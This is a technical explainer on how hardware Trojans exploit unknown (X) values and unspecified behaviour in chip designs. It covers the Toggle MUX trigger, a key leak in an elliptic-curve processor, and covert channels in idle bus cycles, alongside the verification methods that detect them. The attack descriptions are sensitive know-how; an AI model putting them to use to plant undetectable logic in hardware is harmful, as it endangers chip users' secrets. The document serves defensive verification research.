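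The controller puts each core to sleep and wakes it up. Broadcom had tested it with extensive random simulation, directed tests of the whole chip and a lint tool, none of which had exposed the problem. A formal reset analysis then listed four flip-flops (one-bit registers) whose values were still unknown in the first cycle after reset and became known one cycle later. One of them fed the controller's state machine, which left its power-on state early if the flip-flop started with the wrong value. In simulation, the unknown value (X) always counted as false, so the state machine stayed in that state. Broadcom found the bug before sending the design to be manufactured.

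Simulators can't simply abandon X-optimism, because simulated resets depend on it. In many designs, a reset takes effect when its signal falls to 0. That signal is X at the start of a simulation, and Verilog counts a change from X to 0 as a falling edge. If only a change from 1 to 0 counted, some registers would stay unknown.

### A trigger that is 0 in simulation and 1 in hardware

An attacker can exploit the same discrepancy. The best-known demonstration involves FPGAs, chips whose logic the user configures after manufacture. An FPGA's building blocks, called primitives, range from small lookup tables to complete arithmetic units, and simulation requires a Verilog model of each one. The primitives already exist in silicon, so these models serve only to predict their behavior.

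*Toggle MUX* (Krieg et al., 2017) uses primitives with X-optimistic simulation models to derive a trigger signal that is 0 in simulation and 1 in hardware. Malicious logic enabled by this signal stays off in simulation and switches on in the chip. Krieg et al. built an example for Xilinx 7 Series FPGAs, and the trigger was 0 in both RTL and netlist simulation. The paper also reports that neither formal equivalence checks nor the Trojan detection techniques of the time can detect it.

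The netlist result is surprising because netlist simulation usually exposes X-optimism. According to Zhao and colleagues, gate models don't have the problem, since synthesis has replaced the "if" and "case" statements with gates. But the netlist of an FPGA design consists of primitives, and an optimistic model of a primitive makes the netlist simulation optimistic too.

Chen and colleagues explain the Trojan with a simplified version. The model of an arithmetic unit produces an X at its overflow output. The X passes into another module, where an "if" statement activates the malicious logic when the signal is 1. The simulator treats the X as false, whereas the chip has a real 0 or 1 there. This version explains the RTL simulation but not the netlist simulation, because synthesis would reduce the "if" statement to a plain wire, which would show X in simulation and could alert an engineer. To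 get a 0 in netlist simulation too, the attacker needs a primitive whose model hides the X.

However, a trigger that is always 1 in hardware needs no rare input, so every test on a real FPGA runs with the Trojan switched on. Such tests would probably quickly expose a Trojan that corrupts results, but they could miss one that leaks data through an output nobody examines.

As a countermeasure, Krieg proposes reconsidering X-optimism in FPGA simulation models. If the models passed unknown values on, the trigger would appear as X in simulation and engineers could trace it. Most design teams can't make this change themselves, because they get the models from the FPGA manufacturer.

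The analysis by Chen and colleagues doesn't need the manufacturer's help. It followed the X from the arithmetic unit to the "if" statement and reported an error, and the researchers then confirmed the Trojan by hand. This is encouraging, but it is a single result from a design already known to contain a Trojan. A large design has many harmless paths for X's, and a tool that reported all of them would be of little use.

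The wider evidence on Trojan detection is also limited. Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, notes that nobody had reported a real hardware Trojan attack, so researchers test their tools on invented examples. He examined 83 designs from TrustHUB, the standard collection, and found that only three met his criteria for a Trojan. In many of the others, the malicious part could not be synthesized. Detection rates on this collection, including the 15 leaks out of 19 that Chen and colleagues found with a separate analysis, are therefore weak evidence of how a tool would perform against a capable attacker.

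### What a check with both values would find

Trying both 0 and 1 for an unknown removes the simulator's optimism, but it doesn't guarantee that a check finds the bug. In Broadcom's power controller, an equivalence check between RTL and netlist would have passed even though the hardware differs from the simulation, because the netlist matches the RTL for either starting value of the flip-flop. With one value, the state machine stays in its power-on state in both designs, and with the other, it leaves that state in both.

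A property check could have found the bug by checking that the state machine stays in its power-on state during the first cycle after reset. The result depends on how the tool initializes registers without a reset. If it starts them all at 0, and 0 is the harmless value, the proof succeeds despite the bug. If it leaves their initial values free, the solver can assign the harmful value and produce a counterexample in the first cycle.

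Starting the registers at 0 can be reasonable for an FPGA, because on many devices loading the configuration also sets them to defined values. On a custom chip, their starting values are usually not guaranteed. A team that proves its design correct for an FPGA prototype and later manufactures it as a custom chip should therefore repeat the proof with free starting values.

Uninitialized registers also complicate sequential equivalence checking. Suppose a checker compares an accumulator without a reset with an exact copy of itself. If one starts at 3 and the other at 5, their outputs never agree, and the check fails even though the designs are identical. A checker can avoid this by giving matching registers the same arbitrary starting value. But a pass then shows only that the designs behave alike from equal starting values. The check can't reveal that their behavior depends on those values,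 so the chip may still behave differently from one power-up to the next.

For the Toggle MUX trigger, free register values may not be enough, because the unknown can come from the model of a primitive. What the check returns then depends on how it treats that primitive and on the reference:

- If the reference is the infected RTL itself, the check passes, whatever values it tries.
- If the reference is clean but the checker takes over the optimistic model, the trigger is always 0. The malicious logic never acts, and the check passes.
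- If the reference is clean and the checker allows both values at the primitive's output, the solver can set the trigger to 1 and find the difference.

In the last case, a consistency or equality comparison fails, but the old mode with X free on both sides would still pass.

*X-Attack* (Mahmoud, Hu and Stojilović, 2020) explains that the Trojan goes undetected because the infected design is equivalent to the specification until it runs on hardware. This is true for a checker that adopts the optimistic model. In practice, the missing reference is probably the harder problem, because a company that buys an infected module from a supplier usually has no clean version to compare it with.

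### Simulators that follow both branches

Newer simulators can replace Verilog's rule for unknown conditions with a stricter one. Zhao and colleagues used a feature called Xprop in Synopsys' simulator VCS, which has two main modes. Tmerge executes both branches of an "if" statement and keeps each bit on which they agree, while Xmerge makes the result X even when they agree. The table shows the result c of the statement "if (cond) c = a else c = b" when cond is unknown:

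| a | b | Language standard | Real silicon | Tmerge | Xmerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | X |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | X | X |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | X | X |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | X |

Tmerge matches the silicon in all four rows if X stands for "0 or 1". In the example with the counter, the two branches give 111 and 000, so all three bits become X. If the counter had been at 6, the branches would have given 110 and 111, and only the last bit would have become X.

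Tmerge is still not exact over a whole circuit, because it doesn't track which X's come from the same wire. Xmerge adds more false unknowns at "if" statements where both branches give the same value.

A second Broadcom bug shows what a merge mode can find. An audio module with 16 channels had worked in earlier chips, and for a new chip the designers added a seventeenth channel for debugging. They extended the tests to cover it, and they all passed. Months after the silicon arrived, engineers found that the system hung whenever they used the new channel, numbered 16 because the count starts at 0.

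The cause was an index that sometimes reached 17, one past the end of the array. The simulator returned an X for the read, treated it as false and sent a state machine back to idle. In the chip, the state machine could instead stay in the state that grants a request. The existing tests for that channel had always exercised the bug, but treating X as false had hidden it. When the engineers switched on Xprop and reran the tests, they failed.

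Merge modes still depend on the tests, because no X appears unless a test drives the index to 17. They also work only where engineers switch them on. Broadcom used Xprop only for the synthesizable part of the design. A simulation model for an FPGA primitive often falls outside that part, so the same setup might well miss the Toggle MUX trigger. However, Zhao and colleagues say the feature could, in theory, help with models that can't be synthesized.

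Two-state simulation resembles Turpin's test with all 1s and all 0s, but it gives each X a random value and repeats the tests with new random values. These runs are likely to find a bug that half of the possible starting values trigger, but they are likely to miss one that only a single combination of values triggers.

### Formal X-propagation tools

A formal X-propagation tool doesn't need tests. It generates a property for each important signal, stating that no X can reach it, and then tries to prove these properties. Broadcom used a tool from Jasper Design Automation, which Cadence later bought. The tool checks clocks, resets, output ports and the conditions of "if" and "case" statements. It either proves each property, finds a counterexample, or proves the property only for a limited number of clock cycles.

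On the power controller, setup took a few minutes and the tool quickly reported several violations, all caused by the one flip-flop. On the audio module, the team ran the tool only after finding the bug, to see whether it would have helped. It quickly reported many violations in the small submodule that contained the faulty index, again with a single cause. On the whole module, with a two-hour limit, it reported none. Every result there was a proof for a limited number of cycles, and the known bug took more cycles than that to appear.

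A simpler check, run on the whole module, found the bug. The tool tested whether any array index could go out of range instead of following X's through the design. This check needed almost no setup and soon returned counterexamples. Zhao and colleagues conclude that engineers should first look for the sources of X and only then check how far the X's travel. They recommend running the full analysis on the smallest module that both produces and uses an X.

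The formal tool also helped check the workaround for the bug. Changing the hardware would have been expensive, so Broadcom decided to disable the faulty channel in software. The full set of simulation tests passed with this change. The engineers then described the software's behavior to the formal tool as assumptions, and it proved every X property, including those that had failed before. This proof is stronger evidence than the simulation, provided the assumptions match what the software does.

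Two bugs in two designs don't establish how well such tools perform in general. Zhao and colleagues don't report the total number of properties, the number of false alarms or any run times other than the two-hour limit. Both bugs were real and had escaped extensive testing, so the method clearly has some value, but it is unclear how much engineering time it requires on an ordinary design.

When part of a design can't be synthesized, engineers give it to the tool as a black box, and the tool ignores its contents. Broadcom assumed by default that no X comes out of a black box. If a team treated an FPGA primitive this way, the tool would never examine an X from that primitive and could miss the Toggle MUX trigger.

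### The price of fewer unknowns

The most direct remedy is to reset every register. Zhao and colleagues recommend this, especially for registers that affect control signals, clocks and resets, and argue that the area saved by omitting a reset rarely justifies the risk. They give no area figures, so this is a judgment from experience. Their argument is most convincing for control logic, where one wrong bit can send a state machine into the wrong state. A wide data register that loads new contents on every clock cycle benefits much less from a reset, and such registers can take up a lot of area.

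Designers can also misjudge which registers are safe to leave without a reset. Zhao and colleagues point out that the starting value of a register that divides a clock's frequency by two matters if the slower clock drives latches or registers that respond to a falling edge. A common argument for leaving out the reset is that the slower clock can start at either 0 or 1, which overlooks this case.

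Stricter simulation rules add no area, but they take up engineers' time, as the pessimism of ordinary netlist simulation suggests. When a simulator adds 000 and 01X, it returns three unknown bits, although only the last one is in doubt. The paper *X-Propagation Woes* describes how such false unknowns lead to unnecessary debugging. Engineers at Broadcom cleared them by repeatedly forcing signals to known values and rerunning the simulation. Each forced value is an assumption about the chip, and a wrong one can hide the kind of bug the simulation was meant to find. Xmerge brings some of this work forward to the RTL, so Tmerge is the better choice for routine tests.

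Broadcom's method still did not cover power-gated blocks. The formal tool could not read the power specification, so it did not generate the X's that appear when a block switches off.

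## The elliptic-curve processor: a key leaked through X assignments

The Toggle MUX Trojan relies on an unknown value that nobody wrote into the code. An attacker can also use the X's that designers write on purpose, which are easier to exploit because the specification permits any value in their place. Fern, Shrikant Kulkarni and Kwang-Ting Cheng presented such a Trojan at the International Test Conference in 2015, along with a test that finds the X's an attacker could use. They tried both on a processor for elliptic-curve cryptography.

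They assume a clean version of the RTL exists. The attacker changes this RTL or the resulting netlist and wants the change to pass an equivalence check against the clean version. Once the chip is in use, the attacker reads the secret from its outputs.

### A four-bit module that may output its key

A small module shows how the Trojan works. It takes four bits of data, a secret four-bit key and a two-bit control signal, and stores a four-bit result in an output register. The RTL specifies the result for three control values and assigns X for the fourth.

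| Control | Clean RTL | A compact netlist | Netlist with the Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | data | data | data |
| 01 | data XOR key | data XOR key | data XOR key |
| 10 | NOT data | NOT data | NOT data |
| 11 | X | NOT data | key |

The third column comes from a formula that an honest synthesis tool might choose. For a data bit d, a key bit k and control bits c₁ and c₀, each result bit is

d XOR (c₁ OR (c₀ AND k)).

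When control is 11, data and key together have 2⁸ = 256 possible values, and four result bits are unspecified for each. That makes 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 free bits in the truth table, so 2¹⁰²⁴ different functions are allowed for this one case, including one that copies the key to the output.

Fern used Conformal to compare the clean RTL with the infected RTL, and then with an infected netlist. Conformal found no difference in either comparison.

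A perfect sequential checker would also have to pass the infected module, because the module conforms to the specification for any sequence of inputs. When control is 11, the specification permits all 16 results, including the key, and in every other cycle the module computes the required result. An equality comparison would fail for the infected module, but it would also fail for the compact netlist.

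If tests set the control signal at random, the Trojan is active in a quarter of all cycles, so detection methods that look for nearly unused logic miss it.

Fern calls the module contrived, and it has a weakness as an example. When control is 01, anyone who knows the data can work out the key without the Trojan by XORing the result with the data, so the Trojan helps only an attacker who doesn't know the data. This weakness doesn't affect the argument about conformance, which would be the same for a module that kept its key secret in the other three cases.

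The freedom to choose don't-care values also has legitimate uses. Fern compares the Trojan to a form of watermarking in which a design's owner hides information in those values.

### When a free bit is dangerous

To define precisely which free values are dangerous, Fern treats each bit of an X assignment as a separate signal, dcᵢ, which may be 0 or 1. Let O be the set of attacker-observable signals. The bit dcᵢ is dangerous if there is an input sequence T and a signal o in O such that

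o(T, dcᵢ = 0) ≠ o(T, dcᵢ = 1).

Such a T is a distinguishing input sequence. If a Trojan ties dcᵢ to a secret bit, the attacker can read that bit from o whenever T occurs. O should contain all outputs of the design unless the team has reason to exclude some.

If a team lacks the resources to assign fixed values to all dangerous bits, Fern suggests ranking the bits by how many distinguishing sequences each one has. The ranking improves if it also accounts for how often each sequence occurs in normal use and whether the attacker can force it to occur.

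This definition covers X's that an engineer looking for ordinary bugs would ignore. A serial multiplier, for example, takes many cycles to produce a result, and its output doesn't matter for correctness until the result is ready. An X on the output before then is not a bug, but it is a possible leak, because the attacker can read the output in those cycles too.

### Two copies that differ in one bit

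The test for dangerous bits builds on a method that Turpin proposed in 2005 for finding X bugs. *Challenges of VHDL X Propagation Simulations* also credits the method to him. He compared two copies of the same design, which can disagree if an X has a different value in each. According to EDACafe, an industry website, Turpin ran the comparison as a sequential equivalence check in Solidify. The method was particularly important for companies like ARM, whose RTL goes through several different synthesis flows.

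Fern uses a combinational check instead, which is much faster. Her program relies on Yosys to find every X bit in the RTL. For each bit, it writes out two copies of the design, one with the bit set to 0 and one with it set to 1. ABC then builds a miter from the two copies and searches for a case in which they differ:

z = 1 if F(i, s, d, dcᵢ = 0) ≠ F(i, s, d, dcᵢ = 1), and z = 0 otherwise.

Here i stands for the inputs, s for the current register contents and d for all the other don't-care bits, which both copies share. F consists of all the outputs and all the values about to enter registers. If z can never be 1, the bit is safe.

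The solver must be free to set the other don't-care bits in d to any values, because one X bit can block another's effect on an output. Suppose an output is the AND of two X bits. If the test held all other X's at 0, neither bit could change the output and both would appear safe. An attacker could still set one of them to 1 and leak a secret through the other. With the other bits free, the solver finds this case.

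Free bits also make it possible to detect Trojans that use several X's at once. If changing a group of bits together changes an output, changing them one at a time must change the output at some step. The test for the bit changed in that step finds the difference.

Because the check is combinational, it can flag harmless bits as dangerous. A bit may affect a register but never an output, or the solver may assign the registers values that never occur. The check can't miss a dangerous bit as long as F includes every output and every register, because a bit that can't change any of them in a single cycle, whatever the registers contain, can't change them over many cycles either.

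To remove some of the false alarms, Fern adds a function L(s) that is 1 for unreachable register settings. The solver then looks for a case in which

w = z AND NOT L(s)

is 1. L may leave out some unreachable settings, which only means that a few false alarms remain. It must never include a reachable setting, because the test could then miss a real leak.

### One dangerous bit out of six

A second example shows why reachability matters. It extends the four-bit module with a counter that runs from 0 to 4 and starts again. The counter selects a four-bit pattern, and when control is 11, the module now outputs

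data XOR (p₃, p₂ AND n₂, p₁ AND n₁, p₀ AND n₀),

where p₃ to p₀ are the bits of the pattern and n₂ to n₀ are the bits of the counter. The RTL fixes the pattern for counter values 0 to 3. At 4, the pattern is 1XX1, and for any higher value it is XXXX. That makes six X bits.

| X bit | Counter value | Reaches the output when | Without reachability | With reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₃ | 5 to 7 | always | dangerous | safe |
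| p₂ | 5 to 7 | n₂ = 1 (5, 6 and 7) | dangerous | safe |
| p₁ | 5 to 7 | n₁ = 1 (6 and 7) | dangerous | safe |
| p₀ | 5 to 7 | n₀ = 1 (5 and 7) | dangerous | safe |
| p₂ | 4 | n₂ = 1 (4) | dangerous | dangerous |
| p₁ | 4 | n₁ = 1 (never) | safe | safe |

The counter's value 4 is 100 in binary, so the AND with n₂ lets p₂ through, while the AND with n₁ blocks p₁. The combinational test detects this without reachability information and classifies p₁ at this value as safe. It classifies the other five bits as dangerous because it doesn't account for the fact that the counter never goes above 4. ABC can compute the unreachable settings of such a small circuit, and once L excludes them, only p₂ at counter value 4 remains dangerous. The designer has to fix this bit and can leave the rest to the synthesis tool.

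### The processor and its Trojan

Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on point multiplication, which takes a point P on a curve and a secret number k and computes G = [k]P, the sum of k copies of P under the curve's rule for adding points. Finding k from P and G is extremely hard, but computing G is fast because the processor can work through the binary digits of k from left to right. Starting from P, it doubles the current point for each digit after the first and also adds P if that digit is 1. For k = 13, or 1101 in binary, it goes from P to 2P, 3P, 6P, 12P and 13P.

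Fern used a publicly available processor design for FPGAs that performs this operation. It has more than 300,000 gates and 11,232 state elements. It outputs the two 233-bit coordinates of a point, sx and sy, and a signal called done, which becomes 1 when the coordinates are valid. A state machine runs the calculation and finishes in State 38. In each state, it outputs 33 bits that control the register banks and arithmetic units. The designers assigned X to many of these bits in states where they considered the bits irrelevant.

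In State 15, part of a final phase that follows the doubling and adding, the X's include a write-enable bit and address bits for one register bank. A register in this bank drives sy, so sy becomes X in simulation. The final result doesn't depend on this value, so a functional test that waits for done would pass. The Trojan puts the key on sy in State 15 of every calculation and leaves the final point correct. Based on the signal widths in the published code, the key takes up 32 of sy's 233 bits.

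It is less clear than for the four-bit module that an equivalence check would accept this change. The X's are in the control bits, not in sy itself, and only two of the X bits in State 15 turned out to be dangerous. Two bits give the circuit at most four ways to continue from any given register contents, and the resulting values of sy will usually not include the key. A checker that tries 0 and 1 for each X should therefore report a difference. A checker that treats X as a third value, as EQY does for its reference, may have an X at sy and accept any value there. Fern reports Conformal results only for the four-bit module. A Trojan that tied the two control bits to key bits would pass both kinds of checker, but it would reveal at most two bits each time the processor passed through State 15.

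The clean processor may also be vulnerable under this threat model. In the published code, sy follows an internal register throughout the calculation, not just when done is 1. An attacker who can watch sy in every cycle could probably follow the doubling and adding and work out k without any Trojan. Forcing both coordinates to 0 until done is 1 would prevent this and would also make outputting the key on sy a violation of the specification. It would take about 466 AND gates, roughly 0.15% of the design. The example shows convincingly that X's in control logic can reach an output unnoticed, but it is weaker evidence that a well-protected processor would leak its key this way.

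Some projects now routinely check for X's at outputs. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project, provides an assertion that a signal is never X after reset. If attached to sy, it would fail in any simulation of the clean processor that reached State 15. However, the assertion has to run before the attacker inserts the Trojan, because once the Trojan has replaced the X with key bits, sy has a known value and the assertion passes.

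### Which of the 538 bits matter

The processor's RTL contains 538 don't-care bits. The combinational test took a few minutes for each bit, or about a day for all of them run in sequence. It found 231 bits safe and flagged the other 307. Fern divided these 307 into two groups, depending on whether the danger might exist only in unreachable states.

| Class | Bits | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely dangerous | 35 | 2 control bits in State 15, 1 in State 2, and 32 in various other states |
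| Possibly dangerous | 272 | 39 bits assigned only when the state number is above 38, and 233 in an arithmetic module called quadblk |
| Definitely safe | 231 | |

The researchers had already found the opening in State 15 by hand, and the test flagged the two bits they had used. It also flagged 33 dangerous bits they had missed even though they knew what to look for, which is a good sign for the method.

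To settle the 272 doubtful bits, Fern needed to know which states the processor can reach. ABC could not compute the exact set for a circuit this large, with 11,232 state elements. She then used Spyglass, a commercial lint tool that can find X assignments in unreachable code. It showed that the state number never exceeds 38, so 39 of the 272 bits are safe.

Spyglass could not clear the 233 bits in quadblk. The processor reaches the line that assigns them, but an enable signal blocks them from going further. According to Fern, in the processor's normal states this signal is never 1 when the assignment applies. Spyglass can't use this fact because it checks whether a design reaches an assignment, not whether the value then spreads. A property checker might prove it, but Fern only suggests this step. If the proof succeeded, 35 of the 538 bits, or about 6.5%, would need a fixed value.

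Commercial tools can perform the same kinds of analysis, but at the time they had no settings for examining don't cares as a security risk. Tools that analyze only the first cycles after reset would probably stop long before reaching State 15. The combinational test avoids this problem because it can start from any register contents.

### What it costs to fix the values

Fern replaced X bits with 0, synthesized the design again and measured how much the area of each affected module grew.

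| Bits set to 0 | Control module | quadblk |
|---|---|---|
| The 35 definitely dangerous bits | 0.04% | none to fix |
| Both risky classes, 307 bits | 1.80% | 3.87% |
| All 538 bits | 8.00% | 3.87% |

In the control module, nearly all of the overhead comes from harmless bits. The 231 safe bits account for 6.2 percentage points of the 8%, and the 39 bits that Spyglass cleared account for almost all of the rest. A team that uses the reachability result would see an increase of only 0.04% there. Whether it also has to accept a 3.87% increase in quadblk depends on the missing proof about the enable signal. These are percentages of single modules, so the increase for the whole processor would be smaller. The measurements don't cover speed or power.

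Once the dangerous bits are assigned fixed values, an ordinary equivalence check can catch the Trojan. If the designer of the four-bit module specifies 0000 for control value 11, a netlist that outputs the key there differs from the reference for 15 of the 16 possible keys, and the solver needs to find only one of them. The check also works if the attacker changes the RTL, as long as the team compares the changed RTL with the version that has the fixed values.

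Zero may not be the cheapest value for every bit. ARM let a logic minimizer choose the values for its processor core, which probably costs less area, but this is riskier for X's near a secret. A minimizer may replace an X with a function of other signals instead of a constant. In the four-bit module, for example, it could choose

d XOR c₁ XOR (c₀ AND k),

which gives the inverse of data XOR key when control is 11. An attacker who knows the data could then read the key from a netlist that nobody had tampered with. Writing that function back into the RTL would make the leak part of the specification. Constants avoid this, so they are the better choice for the few bits that the test calls dangerous.

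### One design and a clean reference

The test examines X's, so it needs RTL that still contains them. Fern argues that this requirement is mild because an attacker can exploit an X only if a clean version with that X existed first. That is true when the attacker is an employee or a synthesis tool. But a company that buys an infected module usually has no clean version, and the RTL it receives may contain no X's to test.

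The result also depends on a correct list of observable signals. If software can read an internal register that the team left off the list, a proof that an X never reaches an output doesn't rule out leaks through that register. The combinational test partly protects against this mistake because it flags any bit that reaches a register. But like any comparison of logic, it can't detect leaks through power consumption.

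These figures come from one open-source processor, so they may not hold for other designs. The share of dangerous bits depends on how designers use X's, and a control unit with hundreds of X's may not be typical. Running time could also become a problem. Turpin's ARM core had about ten times as many X's, so at a few minutes per test, the tests would take ten days or more on one machine. However, they are independent and could run in parallel.

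No independent group appears to have published a repeat of the processor experiment. *Design for Assurance* (2023), a paper on using functional verification tools against Trojans in purchased modules, cites the 2015 study as earlier work.

The most direct continuation comes from the same group. Fern, San and Cheng (2017), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems*, replaced the X bit with any signal x and added a condition C under which its value shouldn't matter. A solver then looks for two values of x that give different results while C is true:

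C AND (f(x = x₀) XOR f(x = x₁)).

This version can examine a design that may already contain a Trojan, and it can detect leaks even when the code contains no X. Engineers have to supply the pairs of x and C themselves, and Fern and colleagues say the work of identifying these pairs is far from complete. They also found that the combinational check failed on a circuit that stores incoming signals in registers before using them. The comparison always showed a difference when it included the registers, and it missed the Trojan when it left them out. They suggest that a sequential check over a limited number of cycles might solve this.

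*A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021) presents a method that needs no clean reference. The method searches for Trojans in state transitions that the designer left unspecified, so it can supplement the test for dangerous X bits but not replace it.

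## Bus and peripheral signals that no specification covers

Fixing the dangerous X bits protects a design only where the code contains an X, and much unspecified behavior is never written as an X. Apart from registers without a reset, RTL without X's gives every signal a definite value in every cycle, even in cycles where no specification defines that value. Whoever writes the code chooses the value, and a reviewer has nothing to check it against.

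### A buffer between reads

Fern illustrates this with a first-in, first-out buffer (FIFO), which returns data in the order it arrived. When write_enable is 1 and there is room, the buffer stores the word on its input, write_data. When read_enable is 1 and the buffer isn't empty, it puts the oldest stored word on its output, read_data. This description doesn't specify what read_data should be when read_enable is 0. Keeping the last word read would save energy, but that doesn't define the value of read_data before the first read.

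A Trojan needs only a multiplexer that puts a secret from elsewhere in the module on read_data in cycles when no read occurs. Circuits that use the buffer correctly ignore read_data in those cycles, so the chip's calculations all stay correct. If read_data also influences a signal that an attacker can observe, the secret leaks during ordinary operation, without any rare trigger.

An equivalence check finds this Trojan if the attacker adds it to the netlist. Suppose the clean RTL keeps the last word on read_data between reads. A netlist that outputs a secret between reads differs from the RTL, and even a consistency comparison detects the difference because the RTL has no X there. Fern therefore assumes that the attacker changes the RTL or an earlier model, and that no clean version exists.

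Tools that search for triggers find little in the infected buffer. In *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness Assessment for Hardware Assurance*, Hallman, Landoll and colleagues describe a scanner from the tool vendor OneSpin that needs no clean version of the design for comparison. It looks for suspicious patterns, such as a counter that activates a function when it reaches a certain value. The FIFO Trojan doesn't need a counter. When The Aerospace Corporation inserted nine Trojans into three designs, the scanner detected one. Most of the Trojans it missed in the wider trial counted ordinary control events, which made their code look like normal control logic.

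### Rules that apply only during a read

A property check doesn't need a clean version either, but it can prove only the rules that engineers write. The natural rule for the buffer is

(read_enable = 1 AND the buffer is not empty) → read_data = the oldest stored word.

An implication is true whenever its left side is false. A property checker can therefore prove this rule for every reachable state of the infected buffer, because the Trojan acts only in cycles when the rule's left side is false. The proof is correct and complete, but the rule doesn't restrict read_data between reads.

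Input assumptions remove further cases. Without them, a property checker tries inputs that the rest of the chip would never send and reports counterexamples that cannot happen. An engineer might therefore tell the tool to assume that no module reads an empty buffer. The tool then ignores every input sequence that breaks this assumption, so the proof doesn't cover the value returned if another module does read the empty buffer.

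Engineers could write rules for the remaining cycles too, but they rarely have time. Fern cites an estimate that verification takes more than 70% of the resources in hardware development, and rules about values that nobody uses seem the least urgent.

Unchecked cycles can hide ordinary mistakes as well. Fern and Cheng (2019), in *Evaluating Assertion Set Completeness to Expose Hardware Trojans and Verification Blindspots*, used a FIFO based on publicly available code, with room for 16 words of eight bits. They wrote a set of assertions, which are rules that a simulator checks while it runs, and then had a program work out from the simulation records when each output went unchecked. For the data output, it found four conditions:

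- The read port isn't selected.
- The buffer is in reset while the read port is selected.
- The read port is selected, but the read enable signal is 0.
- Both read signals are 1, but the buffer is empty.

A solver then tested whether the output could do anything interesting under each condition. Let C be the condition, o the current value of an output bit and f the formula for its next value. The bit is harmless if the solver proves that one of these expressions can never be true:

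- C AND f, in which case the bit is always 0.
- C AND NOT f, in which case it is always 1.
- C AND (f XOR o), in which case it keeps its old value.

The output passed this test under the first three conditions but failed when the buffer was empty. In the solver's counterexample, another circuit wrote a word to the empty buffer in the same cycle as the read. The buffer should have passed the new word through, but it returned meaningless data. The buffer's designer had overlooked this case and the test plan omitted it, so Fern and Cheng corrected the design and the plan. They then added a Trojan that copied incoming data to the output when only one of the two read signals was 1, and the same analysis flagged it.

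### Planting faults in a UART controller

In her thesis, Fern also looked for unchecked behavior with mutation testing, which doesn't require assertions. Mutation testing measures the quality of a test suite by adding small faults to a design, one at a time, and rerunning the tests. If no test detects a fault, the tests don't check the behavior it changed. In the FIFO, for example, a fault could replace AND with OR in the condition for updating read_data. The output would then change between reads. A separate line controls the buffer's read position, so later reads would still return the right words and the tests would probably pass.

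Many undetected faults have no effect, and engineers can waste a lot of time on them. Fern therefore recorded whether each undetected fault changed an attacker-observable signal during the tests, and whether it changed functional coverage, a record of which planned situations the tests reached.

Her test case was a publicly available UART controller, a peripheral that sends and receives data one bit at a time. It came with a mature commercial test suite of 80 tests and 846 coverage points. She counted 38 bits as observable, including the 32 that the controller sends to the processor over the bus. The tests missed 110 of the 1,183 planted faults.

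| Effect of the undetected fault | Faults | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes an observable signal, but not functional coverage | 30 | Unspecified behavior that could carry a leak |
| Changes functional coverage | 2 | Specified behavior that the tests don't check properly |
| Changes neither | 78 | No real effect |

That left 32 faults to examine by hand. Fern ranked them by how many observable bits they changed, for how long and in how many tests. The top three affected the same line of code, which decides when the controller updates its output on the bus. The original code updates the output only during a valid read. With any of these faults, the output also changes at other times, such as when the processor is writing. The processor ignores the output at those times, so no test failed.

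Fern built a Trojan to show that the opening was real. It put a fixed 32-bit word on the bus during every write, was always active, and didn't interfere with reads. An attacker could replace the fixed word with a secret. She then added a rule that the output may change only after a reset or when the controller acknowledges a read, which detected the three faults and the Trojan.

The rule adds no hardware, but it works here because the clean controller already keeps its output steady. In a design whose output changes harmlessly between reads, the rule would raise false alarms, and the designers would have to change the circuit before using it.

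The next fault in the ranking exposed a mistake in the test suite. The fault made the controller's interrupt signal X for many cycles in 49 of the 80 tests. The suite was supposed to check this signal, but it didn't detect when the signal became X. It would also have missed a signal that kept flipping, as long as both values appeared within ten clock cycles. A Trojan could have used these flips to send data. Functional coverage didn't change under this fault, so the usual coverage report didn't reveal the problem.

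The results are impressive given that only four faults were examined, but the method takes 8,800 test runs just to establish that 110 faults escape all 80 tests, and nobody knows how to tell when enough faults have been tried. It also relies on leaks being active often, so that a simple random fault has a good chance of disturbing the same behavior. It would probably miss a Trojan that activates only on one exact value.

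### A covert channel in idle bus cycles

The opening UART example is one case of a general problem with on-chip buses, which connect processors, memories and peripherals. In ARM's widely used AXI4 protocol, a signal called VALID is 1 when the other lines of a channel carry real data, and those lines may have any value when it is 0. Other protocols mark idle cycles differently, but they also leave many signals unspecified during those cycles.

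*Hiding Hardware Trojan Communication Channels in Partially Specified SoC Bus Functionality* (Fern, San and colleagues, 2016) describes how two infected components can communicate during these idle cycles. One puts data on the idle lines and marks it with an unusual value on an existing control signal. The other recognizes the mark and reads the data. If the components share no wires, a Trojan in the interconnect, the circuit that routes data between them, has to carry the data across. The Trojan does not change legitimate transfers. It also adds none of its own, because test environments often count and log transfers.

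Existing defenses mostly don't address this channel. Access controls block forbidden transfers, but the channel uses no transfer they could block. Encrypting bus data stops one component from reading another's traffic, but two infected components can still exchange messages. Comparing a chip's power consumption with that of a clean chip could reveal the extra activity, but there may be no clean chip if the Trojan was already in the RTL.

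Fern tested the channel in a simulated system with three processors and two small peripherals that add numbers. The processors and peripherals communicated through a Xilinx interconnect that used AXI4-Lite, a simpler version of the protocol. The Trojan let each peripheral see the data that the other returned to a processor. ARM's suite of about 50 protocol assertions ran throughout, and none failed while data moved through the channel. The assertions have the same weakness as the FIFO rule because they describe valid transfers, and the leak takes place between those transfers.

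Fern gave a more realistic demonstration on a Zynq-7000, a Xilinx chip that combines ARM processors with programmable logic. The chip ran a version of Linux with two users, root and an unprivileged attacker. Only root could use the direct memory access (DMA) controller, which copies data between memory addresses without involving the processor. Any user could run a provided program to read the first few words of a small separate memory.

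Root used the DMA controller to copy a four-byte word from one protected address to another. Linux blocked the attacker from reading either address directly, but the attacker then read the small memory and found root's word there. The Trojan in the interconnect had marked the data as it passed, and a Trojan in the small memory's controller had stored a copy, bypassing Linux's permission checks.

The clean interconnect had only one component that could start transfers, so it already connected the data lines to both memories and sent the VALID signal only to the memory involved in the transfer. The Trojan only had to signal to the small memory's controller when the data was real.

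The extra logic was small in all these systems. In the AXI4-Lite systems, its size depended on how many bits the channel carried at once and how many it could buffer.

| System | Flip-flops without Trojan | Lookup tables without Trojan | Extra flip-flops | Extra lookup tables |
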